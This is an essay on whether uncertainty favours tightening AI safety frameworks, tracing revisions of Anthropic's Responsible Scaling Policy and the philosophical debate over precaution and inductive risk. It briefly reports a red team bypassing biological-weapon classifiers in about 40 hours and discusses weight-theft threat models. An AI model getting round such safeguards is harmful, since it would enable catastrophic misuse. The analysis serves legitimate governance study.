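# Does Uncertainty Favour Tightening AI Safety Commitments?

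## What AI safety frameworks commit developers to and how they are revised

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement of the RSP's third version. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such documents, though the RSP remains voluntary.

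Anthropic calls the RSP a "living document" and has revised it eight times since 2023. Some revisions made the policy stricter and others relaxed it. Those that relaxed it have led to a dispute about what a developer should do when it learns that it wrote a rule without knowing enough. It could correct the rule in whichever direction the new evidence points, or treat its earlier ignorance as a reason to make the rule stricter.

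### The if-then form

Anthropic built the RSP on if-then commitments, which require the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. A full commitment of this kind has four parts: a capability threshold, a test, a set of safeguards, and a consequence if the safeguards are missing.

Biological weapons provide the best-developed example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the capability threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's tests for this range from quick checks of a model's biological knowledge to a long trial in a working laboratory. A model that reaches the threshold needs the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.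 These include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content), controls on who may use the model without those filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

The consequence applies when a model has reached the threshold but the safeguards are not ready. Until February 2026, the consequence was a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

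In practice, the test was the weak part. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this range a "zone of ambiguity". It acted as if the model had crossed the line and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Few people on either side of the dispute object to that, but the two sides disagree about what should happen to the rule itself once a developer has learned how poorly it can tell where the line is.

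### What a revision can change

A revision tightens a framework if it requires more of the developer for the same model, and loosens it if it requires less. Whole revisions are often hard to classify this way because they can change five things: where the threshold lies, how sensitive the test is, which safeguards follow, how binding the consequence is, and who decides. Version 2.0 of the RSP, from October 2024, changed nearly all of them.

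Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached the threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help. Version 2.0 reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would only test further and speed up its preparations. According to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic had originally picked these abilities to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and later concluded that they did not call for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. If that judgment was right, version 1.0 contained an early trigger, a threshold that requires safeguards for a model that is not yet dangerous, and loosening it was a correction. In the same revision, Anthropic also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

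The changes to testing are harder to classify. Version 1.0 specified evaluations in advance and set a sixfold safety buffer between the models being tested and the dangerous level. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed tests and buffer, and instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This sounds stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also removes the specific tests that a model could be seen to fail. Anthropic's reason was that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be "overly conservative".

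Version 2.0 also lengthened one of Anthropic's retesting intervals from three months to six. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late and had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence. Those are respectable reasons, though Anthropic did relax both requirements after missing them.

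Safeguards can change while the threshold stays the same. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company reasoned that the biological threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the model's restrictions, was more likely to give them that access than a stolen copy.

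Under version 2.0, Anthropic's board no longer approved evaluations in advance, but the policy added internal critique and outside expert advice on the company's assessments. Deciding whether version 2.0 was stricter overall therefore requires weighing a new threshold and more scrutiny against a longer interval and a lost buffer, and there is no common unit for comparing them.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main change was to drop Anthropic's earlier promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, and to stop if it could not. The policy now has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of its competitors, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them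 unilaterally".

The difference between the lists is clearest for one threshold in version 3.4, which concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Anthropic expects that this would probably require security at about the fourth of the levels the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Before version 3.0, Anthropic alone was bound by a standard of roughly this sort, which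 required it to keep the risk acceptable or not proceed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the zone of ambiguity had weakened its public case that the risks were serious, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the higher levels. On the last point, it cited RAND's judgment that the fifth and highest security level is "currently not possible". Anthropic had never defined most of the higher levels in detail. It acknowledged that it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

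Part of the old promise survives, since Anthropic still commits to delaying development in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. Critics regard dropping the rest as a serious loss. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that version 3.0 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. This accurately describes the text in the general case.

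Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and it added two new instruments. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. For example, in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September.

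Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, what protections they have, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In some circumstances, outside reviewers must see a version with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment. Version 3.0 thus weakened the promise to stop while requiring more disclosure. How far disclosure can replace that promise depends on whether readers of a worrying report can act on it. The policy normally leaves the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it.

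### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated explicitly that the company may pause even where the policy does not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body separate from management, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and required the trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

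Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November, again tightens some commitments and loosens others. Anthropic must now disclose publicly when it redacts a Risk Report, though it notes that its previous report had already done so. But fewer employees are entitled to see the unredacted report, which previously went to all staff with regular clearance and now must go to at least 200. Version 3.4 also narrows the definition of the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

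That threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to AI systems doing the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended filing to the US securities regulator, where the company based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

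Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay only if one of the conditions about competitors also holds. In either case, its plans at this point include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and systematic checks for misaligned behaviour in its models. External review also becomes mandatory for any significantly redacted Risk Report on such models.

The company has nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could strengthen security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".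 A developer can evidently loosen its commitments and still behave cautiously, but it can also abandon voluntary caution without breaking any promise.

### Two conclusions from the same uncertainty

In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic commits to keep updating the policy as it learns more about AI capabilities, safety measures, and a world in which the risk depends on many developers. This wording favours neither tightening nor loosening. The amendment procedure is also the same for removing a safeguard as for adding one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Some of the policy's undertakings do limit loosening. Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as they are now, even if the specifics change,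 and will strive not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. But Anthropic can amend these undertakings by the same procedure.

Defenders of symmetric recalibration, which allows revision in both directions, find this neutrality reasonable. People who did not know where danger begins could have set a threshold too low as easily as too high, and Anthropic believes it set its threshold for autonomous replication too low. A developer that could only tighten its framework would have to keep every threshold it had set too low.

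Their critics accept the premise about ignorance but offer a precautionary reply. A developer that did not know where danger begins may have set a threshold too high, so that a model would already be dangerous before any safeguard applied, and the developer would have had no reliable way of noticing. On this view, discovering that a threshold was a guess is a reason to widen the safety margin and add tests, and does not justify weaker commitments.

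## The argument that uncertainty favours tightening

No critic has published the precautionary reply as a complete argument. Several have stated parts of it, usually while objecting to a particular revision of Anthropic's policy. Put together, and with the missing steps supplied, it runs as follows:

1. When the developer drafted its framework, nobody knew at what level of ability a model becomes dangerous, so any threshold was partly a guess.
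2. A late trigger, which leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, costs far more than an early trigger, which burdens a harmless one.
3. Some of the harm that follows a late trigger may be irreversible.
4. The developer gains from loosening, so others should discount its judgement that a rule is too strict.
5. Therefore, when a threshold turns out to be wrong or impossible to test, the developer should repair it by tightening: lowering the threshold, adding tests or widening the safety margin.

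Since ignorance alone favours neither direction, the case for tightening has to depend on the consequences of error described in the second and third premises. The premise about the developer's gain concerns how far to trust the evidence for a change, and it would still matter if both errors were equally bad.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because they describe what the developer knew when it drafted the rule, and it may know more by the time it revises the rule. If new evidence shows that a threshold was an early trigger, the developer no longer has the uncertainty that justified caution about that threshold. The argument therefore applies fully only where the uncertainty has lasted. It did last for biological weapons, because Anthropic's tests ended in the zone of ambiguity. For autonomous replication, Anthropic claims to have learned that its original threshold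 was too low, and a critic who wants to keep that threshold has to dispute the finding.

### What the critics have argued

Anthropic accepts the premise about ignorance, so the disagreement is over what follows from it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that are not yet present when the company writes the rules.

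Siméon Campos, who heads SaferAI, a French nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, came close to stating the whole argument in 2023, before Anthropic had revised anything. He objected that scaling policies set capability thresholds without first setting a risk threshold, meaning the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. His example was a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. Without a risk threshold, he argued, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place. For example, if the capability threshold for biological weapons is the point at which most people with a life sciences degree could make one, it is unclear whether it would be acceptable for a tenth of them to be able to.

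Campos also rejected ignorance as an excuse. The less engineers understand a system, the harder it is for them to rule out its dangers, so he counts "we don't know" as a failure in established risk management. He granted that this standard is demanding, but did not think that justified lowering it when billions of lives are at stake. On the developer's interest, he pointed out that every AI company considers itself responsible, so an escape clause that lets responsible companies continue because their rivals are reckless would excuse all of them.

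This supplies Campos's premises about ignorance, cost and interest, but his remedy does not require a ban on loosening. A developer that had fixed its risk threshold could still raise or lower a capability threshold as it learned how much risk a given ability brings. It could not increase the risk it imposes on everyone else and call the change a recalibration. Campos has since given the companies some credit, telling the news site Semafor in 2025 that for many of them writing down a plan at all had been "a big step".

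In October 2024, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale after the release of version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced". SaferAI's main complaint was that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, and so was asking the public to trust it. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the company learned more. Version 1.0 had tied one trigger for ASL-3 to a 50% success rate on a list of autonomy tasks. Version 2.0 replaced this with a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or could speed up effective scaling to roughly a thousandfold in a year. SaferAI feared that Anthropic could shift such a loose definition as its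 models improved, particularly under competitive pressure.

The comparison is less direct than SaferAI suggested, because the two definitions concern different abilities, replication and AI research, and another passage of version 1.0 suggested that its listed tasks were only illustrative. Still, a threshold that outsiders cannot check is easier to loosen without anyone noticing. SaferAI's complaint here relied on the developer's interest in the outcome, not on late triggers being worse than early ones.

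Version 3.0 made the argument about living documents public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting at Anthropic, defended the new version on the forum LessWrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had always seen the original as a first attempt, to be improved with experience. A commenter called aysja replied that it was misleading to present dropping the promise to pause as a natural step for a living document. People had expected changes like "adjusting mitigations as they learned more", aysja wrote, and had made career decisions on the understanding that the if-then structure would stay.

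The rest of aysja's comment is the clearest published case for drawing a stricter conclusion from the same uncertainty. Karnofsky had argued that a unilateral pause would do little good while the evidence of danger was too weak to persuade anyone else. aysja answered that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on its size, no company can know which of its models will prove destructive. aysja found this a strange reason to "do away with red lines altogether". Karnofsky himself had said that developers were closer to very powerful AI than in 2023, less confident that they could assess it, and working in a worse political climate. aysja thought Anthropic had responded to this increased danger by becoming more reckless.

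The comment also draws on Karnofsky's admission that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude otherwise. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But aysja saw the pressure as evidence that the company was poorly placed to govern itself, and argued that removing the consequence of crossing a threshold would relieve the pressure only by leaving Anthropic free to deploy unsafe models.

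Uncertainty about where a threshold belongs does not show that crossing it should trigger a halt, the binding consequence that aysja defends. Showing that requires a further argument about what a halt by one company would achieve. But aysja does identify a weak inference. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has less reason to be confident in going ahead, even if it is also less able to persuade others.

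Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically, and that he disagreed with equating flexible policies with reckless ones. Another commenter, who took the strictest position in the exchange, then wrote that many kinds of change to a project are unobjectionable, "but walking back safety commitments isn't one of them".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with aysja on the meaning of "living document". His own objection is mainly about trust. He argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that its commitments were firm, that people relied on that impression, and that breaking the commitments makes future cooperation harder even if the decision was right. He adds that essentially no one, including those who want Anthropic to pause, thinks the company should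 keep its promises purely because it made them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, considers the old policy so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks Anthropic was right to drop it but should still answer for breaking its word.

This complaint is separate from the argument about uncertainty, although the two often appear in the same paragraph. Overwhelming evidence that a threshold was too low would answer that argument, but anyone who had relied on the promise could still complain. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, are also torn. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but they prefer an honest document to commitments that a company will not follow.

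Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also cites, raised a concern closer to the premise about late triggers. Painter feared that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

None of these critics estimates the harm an early trigger would do. The argument depends mostly on the comparison in the second premise, which they support almost entirely by pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe. The closest any of them comes to a figure is an informal survey by Campos, who asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. The survey shows that some informed people were very worried, but a sample of acquaintances cannot establish how the two harms compare. The critics give irreversibility even less attention.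 They plainly take it for granted, since several of them mention extinction, but none makes a separate argument from it.

### Three rules that could follow

"Repair errors by tightening" could mean any of three rules. Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the best estimate after later research is that danger begins at 80%.

- **Never loosen.** The threshold stays at 50% whatever the research shows.
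- **Loosen only on a higher standard of proof.** The developer may raise the threshold, but it needs stronger evidence than it would need to lower it. It might, for example, have to wait until an independent group had repeated the research.
- **Keep a safety margin.** The developer moves the threshold as the evidence moves but always stops well short of the best estimate, at 65% in this case. If the estimate later fell to 60%, the threshold would come down to 45% under the same standard of proof.

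The safety margin is compatible with symmetric recalibration, because it requires the same standard of proof for loosening as for tightening. The caution comes from the distance between the limit and the estimated point of danger. Someone who defends revision in both directions could therefore accept the margin, so the disagreement is over the other two rules.

Hardly anyone defends a general ban on loosening. The LessWrong commenter who objected to any walking back of safety commitments comes closest to doing so. aysja objects to the removal of a whole structure but leaves room for adjusting individual safeguards as evidence comes in. Campos's fixed risk threshold would allow both loosening and tightening. Mowshowitz rejects keeping commitments for their own sake, but he also recalls that version 1.0 promised a much higher bar for changing them than Anthropic eventually applied, so his position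 is closer to requiring a higher standard of proof.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of several developers' policies, gives that standard some practical support. It found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without clear justification. It concludes that when a developer publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Requiring developers to give reasons is a modest burden of proof, and Anthropic already meets part of it by publishing a changelog. Karnofsky accepts that there should be some friction in revising a policy, but he rejects a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He wants critics to ask only whether the change is good on the merits. A defender of the higher standard would answer that nobody can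 judge the merits with confidence.

### What precautionary principles support

Philosophers and lawyers have argued over similar rules for decades, mostly about the environment. The best-known text is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible harm to the environment may not put off cost-effective precautions just because the science is still uncertain.

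Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay but does not say how much precaution to take. Applied to AI, it would stop a developer from withholding safeguards because nobody had yet proved its model dangerous. Anthropic complied with it in that sense when it activated ASL-3. By extension, the principle would also count against dropping a safeguard merely because the danger remained unproven. It allows a developer to drop one when good evidence shows the danger is absent, and because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, the developer can also weigh the drawbacks of triggering a safeguard early. So Principle 15 does not support a ban on loosening. It fits the argument that ignorance is a bad reason to loosen, which is a weaker claim than that ignorance is a reason to tighten.

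Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), showed that the many versions of the principle all combine a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence for that link reaches a certain level, decision-makers ought to apply the remedy. A version can be mild or drastic depending on how it specifies these three parts. The damage might be "serious" or "catastrophic", the evidence might have to show that the harm is likely or only that it is possible, and the remedy might be anything from further research to a complete ban.

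Manson's scheme is useful for testing the three rules because safety frameworks have almost the same form. Under his scheme, a remedy applies only while its conditions hold, so it ceases to apply if new evidence shows that the knowledge condition is no longer met. A critic can derive a ban on loosening from the scheme only by making the knowledge condition so weak that evidence can hardly ever defeat it, for instance by requiring only that catastrophe be possible. Manson argued that a principle this weak defeats itself when it also requires a drastic remedy, because almost anything might lead to catastrophe, including the remedy. For example, a halt by a careful developer might leave the most powerful models in the hands of a careless one, and under this standard that possibility would be enough to forbid the halt.

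Stephen Gardiner tried to save a strong version of the precautionary principle by limiting where it applies. His *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he held that maximin is reasonable under three conditions: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which rules out most of the merely imaginable catastrophes that cause problems for cruder versions.

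For AI, the condition about probabilities is easy to meet at the higher thresholds, where experts' estimates of risk differ enormously. The condition about unacceptable outcomes is met if a catastrophe is a realistic possibility. The condition about gains is harder to meet and depends on what the threshold triggers. Classifiers that block dangerous biology questions cost some money and inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but most people would accept this for protection against a pandemic. Halting a company's development altogether means giving up far more, possibly including life-saving medical advances.

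Gardiner's argument also requires that the cautious option guarantee a tolerable minimum. A halt by every developer might do so, but if one stops while the others continue, the worst outcome is still possible and maximin no longer clearly recommends stopping. His principle therefore supports adding safeguards under deep uncertainty, and perhaps an industry-wide halt, more firmly than a halt by one company. It does not support keeping a rule after the uncertainty is resolved, because maximin is reasonable only under that uncertainty.

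Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers the version of the principle best suited to a dispute about revision. Steel starts from the requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, then adds that precautions must be proportionate. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. It also requires efficiency, which means preferring the less costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test. Cass Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself, is strongest against versions that fail this test.

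To be consistent, both sides must apply the same standard of harm and evidence to early and late triggers. Suppose a critic recommends a lower threshold because there is a credible scientific account of how a model could help someone cause a pandemic. The critic must then ask whether there is an equally credible account of how the lower threshold would lead to a disaster of similar size. If there is only loose speculation about competitors, the lower threshold passes. If there is such an account, the lower threshold fails, and the critic has to find a different precaution or a more exact principle.

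Efficiency conflicts directly with the ban on loosening, because Steel's principle would favour dropping an expensive safeguard if a cheaper one gave the same protection. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Whether that change was justified depends on whether theft really was the less likely route to a biological attack. On Steel's view, it would have been a mistake to reject the change simply because it loosened a requirement. But he would not let a developer cite uncertainty as a reason to loosen a requirement either, and showing that a threat is hard to measure does not show that the cheaper safeguard is enough.

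### The cost of error and the standard of evidence

The strongest philosophical support for the precautionary reply comes from work on inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, it is reasonable to want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective.

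Rudner's argument also applies to thresholds. If a developer wrongly concludes that a threshold is too strict and loosens it, the trigger will come too late, whereas wrongly tightening it will make the trigger come too early. If late triggers are much more harmful, the developer should demand stronger evidence before loosening the threshold than before tightening it. Rudner's reasoning therefore supports the higher standard of proof without any special principle of precaution. The conclusion depends on which error is more harmful, so someone who believed early triggers were worse could use the same reasoning to demand stronger evidence for tightening.

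Rudner's argument also cannot justify a ban on loosening. Loosening requires more evidence when a mistake would be more serious, but as long as the harm from a mistake in either direction is finite, some amount of evidence would be enough. Drug regulators, for example, require a great deal of evidence before approving a medicine, but they still approve some.

Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moves partway towards this position. Karnofsky explains that a Risk Report is supposed to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is", without having to show that the company has met a set standard. He expects this to make honesty easier. But Rudner had already considered a reply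 like Jeffrey's and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Somebody at the company must still decide when the evidence is good enough to call a risk "low", and the consequences of being wrong matter to that decision too.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem at an earlier stage, when scientists produce the evidence. One of her cases was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer, with the lowest counts in a review sponsored by the paper industry. Many slides were borderline, and there is no neutral way to read them. Classing them as cancer will raise more false alarms about dioxin, while classing them as harmless will miss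 more real dangers.

Evaluators face similar choices when they test an AI model. They must decide how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and whether to count an answer that is right in outline but wrong in one detail as a success. If they resolve every doubtful case in favour of a low score, a high standard of proof later on gives little protection, because the evidence decision-makers receive is already biased towards low scores. A critic who wants decisions about loosening to depend on the consequences of error should therefore want the scoring of tests to depend on them too.

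Douglas also argued, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence. This limit applies to both sides. The horror of an engineered pandemic is a good reason to demand strong proof that a model is safe, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. Similarly, the damage a halt would do to Anthropic is not evidence that its model falls below a threshold. The pressure Karnofsky described was pressure to make this mistake in the company's favour.

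Requiring both a safety margin and a higher standard of proof risks counting the greater harm of a late trigger twice. In the earlier example, a developer that keeps its threshold at 65% when its best estimate is 80% may already have fully accounted for that harm. If so, and good evidence then raises the estimate to 90%, the harm of a late trigger gives the developer no further reason to refuse to move the threshold to 75%. A critic who still wants extra proof needs a different reason, most obviously the developer's own interest. The people who produced the new estimate may profit from it, and a margin calculated from that estimate doesn't protect against any resulting bias.

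## The argument for revising in both directions

Karnofsky starts from the same uncertainty as the critics but draws almost the opposite conclusion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls any rigid commitment a double-edged sword. Such a commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well enough to write the right rule, but harder to do the right thing if it guessed badly. So the less confident a company is that it can write a good rule, the more it should worry about being bound by the rule it writes.

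### Uncertainty and rigid rules

Karnofsky thinks a bad rule can push a company into an action that makes the world less safe. He thinks it can also require something that reduces risk but is so burdensome relative to its benefit that it provokes a backlash and discredits safety policies generally.

Karnofsky applies this to the promise to pause. He believes a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. But he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule, because they depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence of danger convincing. He would keep the option of pausing without promising to use it. He is also wary of a promise that Anthropic will pause unless it has evidence that its competitors have taken certain precautions. Anthropic knows little about the models its rivals use internally,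 so such a promise might force it to stop, and lose a great deal, when nobody thought stopping was wise.

This inference is also one-sided, because it makes uncertainty a reason to promise less, much as the precautionary reply makes it a reason to promise more. A defender of symmetric recalibration can draw a more modest lesson. The danger Karnofsky describes comes from being unable to correct a rule, so a company that can move its thresholds in both directions can more safely set precise ones early, because a bad guess will do less damage.

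A ban on loosening commitments could also lead companies to promise less from the start. Karnofsky complains that many people see revisions towards less self-binding as "inherently dishonorable", and says that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023. A company that knows it can never relax a rule has reason to set its thresholds high and promise only the safeguards it is sure it can deliver.

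The evidence for this effect is mostly Karnofsky's account of what he would have done, but version 3.0 contains one example of the fear of regretting a commitment leading to a later trigger. Karnofsky thinks the threshold at which external review becomes mandatory should ideally be lower. Anthropic set it high partly because review was still experimental and the company feared committing to it when no suitable reviewer might be available.

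### What makes a goal worth setting

Karnofsky wants safety policies to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. He worries that burdensome measures with small benefits take safety-minded staff away from more important work, turn other people against safety policies, and encourage employees to follow the letter of a rule they find unreasonable while ignoring its purpose.

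This measure suits someone who, like Karnofsky, hopes to reduce risk bit by bit. It is less attractive to anyone who thinks small improvements will not prevent a disaster. A safeguard that cut a 10% risk of catastrophe to 9% for almost nothing would score better than one that cut it to 1% at great expense, even though the first would leave most of the risk in place. The ratio ranks measures against each other but does not establish how much risk is acceptable, the same shortcoming Campos originally criticised in these policies.

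Karnofsky also proposes that a public safety goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning still a good use of effort if circumstances change. He compares a company to someone running five kilometres, who will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

Karnofsky's best example of a goal that worked is resistance to jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to build classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partners to run the same classifiers. He believes the company would not have done all this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that the result was worth so much effort.

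A commenter on his post doubted the achievement and estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours. That estimate relied on an example involving a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. One of the people behind the example replied that their team had later bypassed the biological filters too, and that the flaw had since been fixed. They said the bypass took about 40 hours of work, so the filters were evidently harder to beat than the commenter thought.

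The goal of ASL-3 security did less well on these tests. Some employees thought it required preventing even sophisticated colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, which made it achievable but not very ambitious. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky calls these a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected more ordinary security as a result.

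Karnofsky thought the goals for the higher levels were nowhere near achievable. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

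These are good tests of whether a goal will motivate a company, but they cannot show where danger begins or what protection would be enough. If adequate safeguards are out of reach, the achievability test will always favour a weaker goal, however dangerous the model. It can also favour a stricter goal once the company can do more, and Karnofsky says a later version of the policy may tighten its commitments about competitors if the old problems have mostly gone. But symmetric recalibration requires a framework to change with the risk, and one built only on achievable goals would change with the company's abilities instead.

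### Honesty about what a company will do

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend version 3.0 on different grounds. Their initial reaction was "rather negative", but they came to think that Anthropic had chosen the best of three options.

Anthropic could have honoured its promise to pause, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could instead have kept the promise and used its escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought that relying on the clause would tempt the company to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. They preferred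 the remaining option of dropping the promise, explaining why, and introducing other measures.

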